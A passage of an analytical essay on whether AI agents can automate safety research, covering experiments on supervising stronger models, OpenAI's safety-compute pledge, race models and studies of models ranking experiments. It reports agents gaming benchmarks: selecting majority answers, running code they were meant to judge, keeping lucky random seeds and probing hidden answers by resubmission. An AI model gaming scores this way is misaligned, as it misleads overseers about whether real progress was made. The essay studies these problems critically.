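They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point improvement was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the method described in the full report had scored 0.78, so nobody seems to have tested the 0.97 method at that scale. The method they tried needed the larger model to have clear preferences before training, and on the production data these were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues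 suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely. One failed attempt is weak evidence against the approach, but the experiment did not demonstrate an improvement to a model that Anthropic sells.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the student to choose it instead of following the teacher. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. Some trained the same model repeatedly with different random settings and kept the version that happened to score best. Others worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting the set and seeing whether the score went up.

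None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries, so they don't explain the 0.97. But some of the shortcuts on maths and code also scored well on test questions from a different source, which is the usual check for this problem. A laboratory that funded whichever safety method scored highest could have funded one of these shortcuts.

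### Ten failures with benchmarks

A second Anthropic project answers some of the doubts about transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The score combined three to five safety benchmarks and fell to zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them.

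The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding chips for the experiments, while they paid the researchers $150 an hour.

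They also used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit. The version Anthropic released after its full training closed 72%. Compared with the April experiment, this is much better evidence that agents can do useful safety work on commercial models, although the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured the result.

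People contributed less to the choice of ideas than they had in April. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. Agents in both groups could use a survey of earlier research, which may have served the same purpose as the vague starting points in April. People still chose the ten problems and the benchmarks.

The study's later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops the word "reliably". As a side effect, the reported method for each of the ten problems also reduced the ability to follow instructions, by around ten points in five of them. These methods still passed the check for lost capabilities because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

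Neither project compared safety research with capability research, so neither shows that automation helps safety at least as much. Agents are also very good at capability work that can be scored. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Chen and colleagues expect that safety research may improve more slowly than capability research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some of the worst failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

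### A shift towards questions with a score

Anthropic acknowledges that the problem it picked in April was unusually easy to automate because it had a single objective measure of success. If agents can do only the part of safety research whose results can be scored, that part will grow fastest.

Suppose ten people work on safety, five on questions with a score and five on questions without one. Agents then take over the scored questions and do as much work as fifty people. If all ten people move to the unscored questions, the amount of unscored work doubles, as the optimists hope, but its share of all safety research falls from 50% to 17%. If five of the ten have to spend their time checking what the agents produce, the amount of unscored work stays the same and its share falls to 9%.

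A smaller share is not a loss if people still answer the unscored questions before they need the answers, and in the first case they would answer them sooner. The danger is that managers may see many safety results, conclude that safety research is going well, and give the remaining people and chips to whatever is producing those results. The laboratory's safety share could even rise while this happens, since that figure doesn't distinguish between kinds of safety research.

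The neglected questions could be important. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents would have nothing to optimise for in these cases. Even on the ten problems in the study, the agents stayed close to established approaches. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique from an earlier paper.

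Carlsmith answers that automating experiments would help automate conceptual work later. Agents could run huge numbers of tests on methods for checking AI research, and people could use the best of those methods on research that experiments can't test. Carlsmith accepts that this takes time and compute, and that a laboratory might not invest enough of either.

### Giving more questions a score

The optimists also think researchers can develop scores for questions that lack them. Leike lists several areas where they already have. PGR measures progress on supervising stronger models, automated audits measure how well a finished model behaves, and automated attacks measure how well safeguards contain a model that might be working against its users. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a detailed marking guide, letting agents optimise for it, and revising it until it is hard to cheat.

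In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the pseudonymous forum writer frmsaul argues that safety researchers should build many more benchmarks for automated safety research. AI laboratories already have benchmarks for automated capability research, and some data companies sell tasks for it. On this view, part of the imbalance exists because nobody has done the equivalent work for safety, which makes it easier to correct than the pessimists assume. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and that some questions are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

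The August project illustrates the work involved. Chen and colleagues needed several benchmarks from different sources for each problem, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to new tests. They kept another benchmark hidden, read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every candidate benchmark, and had a separate model inspect the agents' code for cheating before each run. A later check still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents retesting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, so somebody has to keep replacing them.

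Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. This is skilled work, and safety research is short of people who can do it. Automation would not end that shortage, but it could let each hour of human work direct many more experiments.

A harder problem is that researchers can calculate PGR only because they have the correct answers, which they hide from the agents. Nobody would have those answers for a model that understands a subject better than any person. One way round this is to practise on questions that some people can answer. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who don't know string theory to judge work in that field with AI help, then comparing their verdicts with established results. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar proposal, and also suggest using finished research projects that are too recent to have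 been in a model's training data. These tests would measure how well people can supervise AI research when the answers are known, but researchers would still have to judge whether the same methods work on questions nobody can answer yet.

Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although its research on supervising AI focused on them for much of the year. Agents could eventually write the missing benchmarks, which would again relieve the shortage of people. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such benchmarks would be more likely than human-written ones to contain flaws that are hard to spot, and that every later project optimising for a flawed benchmark would inherit the flaw.

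## The case that company incentives, not models, set the balance

A third view of the risk is that competition, revenue and leaders' preferences determine how much safety research a company does, and a ranking model only carries out that decision. If executives want 2% of research compute to go to safety, even a perfectly fair model can only affect which safety projects get it. If they want 20%, they can reserve it or overrule any ranking that gives safety less. Better benchmarks could help the company recognise good safety research, but they wouldn't give it a reason to fund any.

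People put capability research first long before they had models to rank experiments. The best-documented case is OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety research.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023, when it announced Sutskever and Leike's "superalignment" team, and gave itself four years to fulfil it. The pledged compute was for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

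OpenAI's 20% promise covered only the compute it had already secured, not chips it bought later. Suppose the company had 100 units of chips in July 2023 and doubled its stock every year (an invented rate). Setting aside 20 units would take 20% of its compute at the start but only 1.25% after four years. Spreading them out as 5 units a year would take about 0.3% by the end.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. Leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One person said nobody had explained to the team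 how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Without a yearly minimum, the team could not show in any given quarter that OpenAI had broken its promise.

Tech Brew, summarising later reporting by the New Yorker, puts the team's actual share of compute at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The team published an early study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the problem Anthropic's agents later worked on. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

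Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the anonymous sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, a falling-out between executives can't fully explain the shortage, and OpenAI's ordinary priorities probably played a large part.

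OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's report. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, US senators asked how the company would meet the 20% commitment, or what percentage it was giving to safety research instead. OpenAI replied that it had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still upholding it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI also described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional to the new team's work, so counting that work towards the 20% would change what it had promised. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still technically meet the commitment.

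Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 remaining members, and folded its work into broader research efforts (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). By late August, at least eight other researchers had left, including the cofounder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024). Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, contrasts the new arrangement with keeping safety researchers "cloistered", but grants that critics had good reason to doubt it would give safety enough priority. Working alongside the main research teams might give safety researchers better access to large models, but it also makes their compute harder to count.

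Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's criticism by describing an approach with "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models already in development than on theoretical methods for making future models safe. Pessimists expect a ranking model to favour safety research that produces quick results, but OpenAI's leaders seem to have reached that preference without one.

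### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's treatment of one team could reflect internal politics, and the evidence from other companies is thinner. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies' commitment to safety still lagged far behind their ambitions for capability, and that even the best performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its findings are weak evidence of how companies divide their compute. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure, but this is an outsider's account of the company's motives.

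Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, another group that the company disbanded in 2024. In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards commerce, saying that the company had become "more like a product-focused organization", NeuronFeed reports. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

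However, competition evidently doesn't rule out devoting a lot of compute to safety. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training of frontier models and said that new safety monitoring was adding about 20% to its compute needs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Anthropic saw no need to pause, so OpenAI accepted a burden that at least one rival did not share. But the extra compute went to monitoring OpenAI's existing models, which it must do to keep using them, while research on controlling future systems has no such immediate use. The episode also supports the claim that leaders set the balance, because they found a lot of compute for safety once they decided they needed it.

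### Why one laboratory's restraint is expensive

The race argument explains why leaders might underfund safety research even if they care about it. A laboratory that moves chips from capability research to safety research may release its next model later and lose customers to its rivals. If the safety research makes a worldwide catastrophe less likely, those rivals benefit too, without having given up any chips. For example, OpenAI announced in 2023 that it planned to share the team's results widely and to help make other companies' models safer.

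In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Some of these people could slow their own company's research, so their appeal to government suggests they think acting alone would harm their companies too much or achieve too little. Anthropic also says it would expect its published figures, including how it divides its compute, to change if companies coordinated their pace.

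*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) formally models a closely related problem. Three laboratories each choose a constant share of their compute for capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value at the end. A year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

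Gan takes the level of danger from an AI Futures Project scenario in which full-speed development lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These figures are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole race. If a single rule bound all three laboratories, they would be better off accepting the extra month whenever

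V ≥ r

where r is the cost of waiting a month, set at 0.25%. A laboratory deciding for itself accepts the month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, κ is how strongly the prize depends on finishing early (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The first term is 0.75%, three times the cost of waiting, because each laboratory ignores the losses that a catastrophe would impose on the other two. The second term is 7.5%, and comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival. The total of about 8.3% is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. A month's delay that reduced the hazard by 5% would therefore be well worth it for the three laboratories together, but none of them would choose it alone.

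| How the laboratories decide | Compute for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses for itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each chooses for itself, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

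If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Two competing laboratories would each put 11% of their compute into capability research, while four would each put in 95%, the most the model allows. None of these results involves a ranking model.

The calculation can't prove that competition drives real laboratories, because Gan chose the value of κ that makes three competing laboratories spend 50% of their compute on capability research. A bigger limitation here is that the laboratories choose how fast to go but can't choose how to split research between safety and capability. Gan does test a requirement that every laboratory spend 25% of its compute on safety. The laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls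 only to about 54%. This response is easier for them than it would be for a real company, because the model gives no value to income from customers. But it shows that the safety share can rise while the race speeds up.

The race argument also applies more to some kinds of safety research than to others. Customers want models that don't deceive them, and a company loses money when its own agents misbehave, so it has a commercial reason to fund research on these problems. It has less reason to fund research on future systems when the benefits of that research would mostly be shared by everyone. Competition would therefore shift safety budgets towards current products, and OpenAI moved in that direction in 2024.

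### What delegation could still change

Even if people set the priorities, letting an AI system choose experiments could change how strongly those priorities affect a laboratory's work. Proponents of this view say that a ranking model applies existing preferences faster and more uniformly, makes them harder to contest, and removes the staff who used to argue for unpopular projects.

The claim about speed has some support. OpenAI reviewed its budgets quarterly in 2023, while the system that Foster and colleagues built makes a new choice after every experiment. If a mild preference for capability research cut safety research's compute by 5% at each reallocation, safety research would keep 81% of its compute after a year of quarterly reviews, but only 7% after a year of weekly ones. This compounding is conjecture. Weekly changes would probably be smaller than quarterly ones, and leaders might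 step in long before the year was over.

Uniformity matters because an unpopular project needs only one supporter with spare chips. If five managers with separate budgets each have a 20% chance of backing a proposal, and they decide independently, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one backer. If all five follow the same model's ranking, its chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues' point that copies of a model share their misjudgements supports this part of the reply. But a company may already have had few independent decision-makers. At OpenAI, senior executives decided on the superalignment team's requests, and the team doesn't seem to have had anyone else to ask.

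It is still unclear whether a ranking would be harder to contest than an executive's decision. The superalignment team knew who had refused its requests, and Kahn could ask those executives for comment. A researcher whose proposal is ranked 600th may not know whom to ask, and a manager can attribute the decision to the score. But a ranking can leave a record. If a laboratory kept every score and showed them to its safety staff, the staff would have firmer grounds for complaint than the superalignment team, which couldn't find out what 20% meant.

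The best evidence for the reply concerns the loss of people who can argue for a project. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing at OpenAI to argue successfully for its compute, and that the team lost this advantage when he stopped working there after the attempt to fire Altman. This suggests that a senior advocate can change how much compute a project gets. But it is only one case, no model replaced Sutskever, and if the shortage really dated from the start, even he had not secured the promised share. It is conjecture that laboratories will have fewer such advocates once models choose experiments. A company could let its researchers spend the time they save arguing about priorities, or it could decide that it no longer needs the meetings where they used to do so.

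### Comparing allocations before and after

Researchers can separate the two views by comparing the same laboratory's allocations before and after it introduces a ranking tool. If the tool only carries out existing priorities, safety's share of research compute should follow its earlier trend and depart from it mainly when the company's finances, leaders or rivals change. If the tool has an effect of its own, the share should depart from that trend soon after the tool is introduced, even if the leaders' priorities have not changed.

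Comparing safety's share before and after a laboratory adopts the tool could mislead, because a rival might release a better model at the same time. Introducing the tool in some research groups before others would help. Suppose safety's share falls from 17% to 9% in the groups that use the tool, and from 17% to 15% in similar groups where people still choose. The two-point fall probably reflects the company's changing priorities, and the other six points would be the best estimate of the tool's effect. Anthropic's published compute figures cover only one week, so they can't be used for this comparison.

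The laboratory would also need to record how often managers overrule the model's ranking, and in which direction. If they regularly restore safety projects that the model ranked low, the final allocation could look unchanged even though the model was biased. The record should include the proposals that researchers write as well as those that get compute. Safety researchers who expect low scores may stop submitting their more ambitious ideas, and the ranking would then seem fair if judged only on the proposals submitted.

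## How well models pick capability experiments, and which kinds they pick

Several groups have tested how well models pick experiments in research scored by benchmarks. They asked models to predict results and compared the predictions with what happened. The models predict well enough to save a good deal of compute. But when agents also propose the experiments, they tend to settle on small, familiar changes.

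### Picking the better of two ideas

In a 2025 study, Wen and colleagues compared their system with human experts at picking the winner from pairs of research ideas. The system was GPT-4.1, trained on past pairs and given a tool that looked up related papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. The researchers then gave 25 specialists 45 of the pairs, all about language models. Five specialists judged each pair, spending a combined total of over 45 minutes on it. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best specialist on each topic after seeing the results would have raised the human score only to 60%.

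They also tested the system on unpublished projects, whose results no model could have seen in training. An earlier study had collected 35 ideas for new ways of prompting models, half from an AI agent and half from human specialists, and researchers had spent about 103 hours carrying out each one. The system predicted whether a new idea would beat an existing method, and it was right on 21 of the 33 pairs that had a clear winner (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

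Some of these questions concern safety. The pairs included comparisons of jailbreaking attacks and also covered alignment, one of the five topics the specialists judged. A ranking model can therefore learn to pick safety experiments too, as long as they produce a score.

A laboratory wouldn't need a large model to predict which of two research ideas will do better on a benchmark. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and recorded which idea won on a particular benchmark, rather than taking a majority vote over several. After training on these pairs, a model with eight billion parameters picked the winner 77.1% of the time. GPT-5, which is much larger but lacked this training, scored 61.1%. A model got credit only if it picked the winner in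 both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best of the small models scored 67.5%.

The small models had learned only from language benchmarks, so they did poorly on other tasks, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The best of them scored 49% on these, not much above GPT-5's 46%. The version that did best on Wen and colleagues' pairs also gave poor explanations. It often said that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A researcher who asked such a model why a proposal had ranked low could get an answer that had little to do with the ranking.

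### Predicting the size of a gain

A laboratory can know which of two ideas is better without knowing whether either is worth running. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested whether current models can predict how much an experiment will change a score. Three models proposed and made changes to programs for eight old data-science competitions, on problems such as recognising dog breeds and spotting toxic comments. Half of the time, the researchers asked for plausible changes that would make the program worse, so that scores would move in both directions. Five models then read the code and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. The table covers 269 ideas, and its last column shows the average real change for each point of change that a model predicted, calculated from the paper's figures.

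| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Right direction | Real change per point predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% | 0.62 |

If ideas follow a bell curve, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest improves on the average idea by about 70% as much, on average, as the best idea would. For Kimi K3, the figure is 36%. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, with Opus 5.5 explaining 94% of the variation on toxic comments but only 39% on dog breeds. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas over those of other models, which matters if a laboratory uses the same model to propose experiments and to rank them.

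Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2. Any careful forecaster with incomplete information shows the same pattern, because the best estimate is only a fraction, r², of a noisy signal, so underestimating large changes doesn't show that a model was too cautious. A forecaster who explained 49% of the variation and discounted by exactly the right amount would have predicted about 1.0, which means Opus 5.5 was slightly too bold. A user relying on its predicted improvements would have found them about a quarter larger than the real ones, as the last column of the table shows.

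The worked example of a laboratory with 1,000 proposals left open whether language models rank by best estimate or by raw signal. A model that reported its raw signal would have predicted 2.0 in this case, so Opus 5.5 is much closer to ranking by best estimate, as are the other four models. In the example, ranking by best estimate gave safety research 5% of the places, not 95%. Bansal and colleagues used only scored tasks, so they couldn't observe whether a model discounts its signal more heavily on subjects where it has less information. But the models do discount, which makes the pessimists' version of the example more realistic.

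### Records matter more than the model

Bansal and colleagues tested what models can predict without records of earlier experiments on the same problem. A laboratory has thousands of such records, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they help. The researchers, mostly at Amazon, collected 2,653 experiments on nine systems. Running the experiments had taken the equivalent of about 20 years on one high-end chip. Some changed how a small language model trained, others how a finished model learned maths or coding, and others how fast a model answered. Claude Opus 5 then predicted the results of experiments it hadn't seen, with and without records of other experiments on the same system.

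With the records, the average correlation between the predicted and actual order of the experiments rose from 0.51 to 0.77 across five systems. Records from other systems raised the correlation less, from 0.63 to 0.73, in a separate test on five systems for training language models. Wang and colleagues also had the model choose three of 16 experiments and calculated how far the best of the three fell short of the best of all 16.

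| Kind of experiment | Random choice | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (bits per byte) | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 |
| Teaching a model maths (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Teaching a model to code (percentage points) | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Making a model answer faster (tokens per second) | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

The language model wasn't always the best judge. For making a model answer faster, a simple statistical method that averaged the results of the most similar past experiments fell short by only 1.62. But that method did badly when its records came from other systems. It predicted that a new version of a training method called Muon would help one system because similar changes had helped others, but that system already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 had predicted the result almost exactly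 without any records.

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the test with 13 language models. The weakest model with records of past experiments had a higher correlation (0.64) than the strongest model without them (0.62). Letting Opus 5 reason without limit raised its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records raised it to 0.89 even at the lowest reasoning setting. These results suggest that a laboratory's archive of past experiments matters more to how well it ranks new ones than its choice of model.

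The archive could also affect which kind of research benefits. In the worked example, suppose its records raise the correlation for capability proposals from 0.51 to 0.77, while the correlation for safety proposals stays at 0.3. Safety's share of the places then falls from about a fifth to about a twentieth, although the laboratory has changed neither its model nor its priorities. An archive of scored safety experiments, if the laboratory has one, should similarly improve predictions for safety proposals. Wang and colleagues mention that better predictions could speed up either safety or capability research, and could favour organisations with large archives.

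### What better choices are worth

Good predictions save compute only if an agent acts on them. Foster and colleagues tested this with their knockout system. An agent writes 15 possible changes to a program, the ranking model eliminates 14 of them in pairwise comparisons, and the agent runs only the one left. They ran the system ten times on each of 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on a single chip for each attempt.

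On their scale, 0 is the worst result that any agent had produced on a task and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chooses among the candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Ranking model | 0.711 |
| Ranking model, after pilot runs | 0.729 |
| Runs all of them and keeps the one with the best validation score | 0.748 |

The last row is a ceiling rather than a practical method, because Foster and colleagues didn't count the time spent running the losing candidates. The ranking model closed about 42% of the gap between random choice and the ceiling without pilot runs, and about 70% with them. In both cases, the guided agent took about 15 hours to match what the unguided agent achieved in 24. The ranking model was the same mid-sized model that wrote the candidates, so the gain came from choosing more carefully rather than from using a more capable model.

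The effect isn't large for any single attempt: on a randomly chosen task, a guided attempt beat an unguided one about 59% of the time, and the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above 50%. Foster and colleagues also tested only one benchmark and one agent design. Still, a laboratory that spends billions of dollars a year on chips would be very interested in cutting computing time by a third for the same results, even if the saving were much smaller on real projects.

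Foster and colleagues also tested ranking models on records of earlier runs. Three leading models picked the better of two candidates 65–67% of the time from the plans, the code and the results of earlier attempts, and GPT-5 reached 79% after five minutes of pilot runs. A candidate counted as better if it, or some later version of it, reached the higher score. These results are harder to interpret because the earlier agent always built on its best program, which biased the records towards ideas with strong early scores. Suppose candidate A first scores 0.60 and candidate B scores 0.55. The agent might then have written 20 further versions of A, one of which reached 0.70, and none of B. The record would show A as the better candidate, even if B would have reached 0.75 with as many further versions.

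Foster and colleagues chose this label to reward long-term potential, but it only captures the potential of ideas that the earlier search developed. A real laboratory's archive probably has the same bias, since people also give up on ideas that start badly. The average scores in the table don't depend on this label.

### Choosing the next step

Much of research taste consists of smaller decisions, such as what to try next when an investigation isn't going well. Anthropic tested Claude on these decisions using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. The company found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, gave various Claude models the work up to that moment, and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's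 suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It chose the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like. In another 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

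A rough calculation combines the two results. If a fraction f of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion this often:

0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

This exceeds one half only if f is above about 0.68, so more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be detours. Real sessions also contain many decisions that are neither, and the 20% covers several models, not just Mythos Preview. But the 64% clearly doesn't mean that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers in general.

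The low figure for strong moves suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring Claude's answers. A harder problem is that nobody carried out Claude's suggestions. The judge had the results of the researcher's choice but could only predict the results of Claude's, and a suggestion that sounds reasonable can still waste a week. The judge may also share the other models' blind spots. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. It concerns only steps within a problem that a person had chosen, so it doesn't show how well Claude would choose the problem itself.

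### Small and familiar changes

In most of these tests, researchers gave the model a fixed set of options. Agents that also come up with the options can narrow a laboratory's research even if they rank them fairly. Wen and colleagues checked whether their ranking model preferred certain kinds of idea. It leaned towards specialised ideas, and was right 81% of the time when the more specialised idea had won but only 62% when it had lost. They found no strong preference between entirely new ideas and small improvements to existing methods. If agents drift towards small improvements, the cause is probably what they propose and what the score rewards.

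He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Beneath the Diff*. Their agents worked for 500 rounds on each of four tasks, such as training a small language model or improving a set of prompts. In each round, the agent changed the code, ran it, and kept the change if the score went up. The number of different kinds of change, grouped by what each was meant to achieve, fell by 50–70%. This decline didn't show up in the lines of code the agents edited, which were as varied at the end as at the beginning. The researchers think the agents began with a strong habit of adjusting the learning rate and similar training settings, and that keeping whatever raised the score reinforced it.

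The narrowing may have done harm, because the agents don't seem to have simply found what works and stuck to it. By round 300, their gains on the score they were optimising were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as their gains on separate tests they couldn't see. Some gap is natural, because the separate tests covered different material. In one task, the agent tuned a model on school maths problems, while the separate tests included science questions and harder maths. The narrowing was also fairly easy to reduce. He and colleagues cut the loss of variety by 69% by favouring neglected kinds of change, rejecting near-copies of recent ones, and undoing changes when results on the separate test fell too far behind. The agents still improved their main score about as fast as before.

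*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes a similar tendency towards "local refinements of whichever metric they optimise". The paper assumes this tendency and doesn't measure it. Its remedy, for a project on simulated four-legged robots, is to write each prediction on an unchangeable card before the experiment and to leave judgements of taste to a single component, which holds a record of the human user's preferences. The system identified a bottleneck that the project had overlooked and revived an abandoned approach. One project without a comparison can't establish that the remedy works, but it is notable that the system's designers relied on a person's taste.

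### Tuning and inventing

The narrowing in He and colleagues' experiment could come from the tasks, which reward tuning. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reward invention instead. Each of its 140 tasks isolates one part of a machine-learning system, such as the rule for updating a model during training, and the agent has to devise a better method for that part. The agent can't raise its score by using a larger model or changing the test, and its method has to work in at least three different settings. A score of 0 matches the worst of several human methods, and 50 roughly matches the best on every measure.

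The best human methods averaged 42.6. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 after testing and revising its method. Experts who reviewed the agents' submissions found that most recombined parts of the human methods the agents had been shown, and that new mechanisms were rare and seldom came with a reason they should help. The comparison favours the human methods, which are the best that whole fields have produced, while the agent got three tests. Opus 4.6 beat the human average on the optimisation and robotics tasks. It fell furthest short on the eight tasks about attacks, privacy and robust training, but GPT-5.4 did comparatively well on those, so models are not clearly worse at safety questions that can be scored.

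Lyu and colleagues then asked the agents to tune existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Several weaker models scored higher when tuning than when inventing, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well at both. If that pattern holds, the preference for tuning may fade as models improve.

Lyu and colleagues' test of allocating compute was less reassuring. For five tasks about training language models, the agents normally got three full-sized runs. The researchers converted the first two into a compute budget that the agents could use as they liked, for instance on many small trial runs before the final one. Four of the five agents did worse with this freedom. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Opus 4.6 used a lot and still did worse. The runs were small and the models date from early 2026, but of the tests covered here, this one is the closest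 to the decision that a laboratory would delegate.

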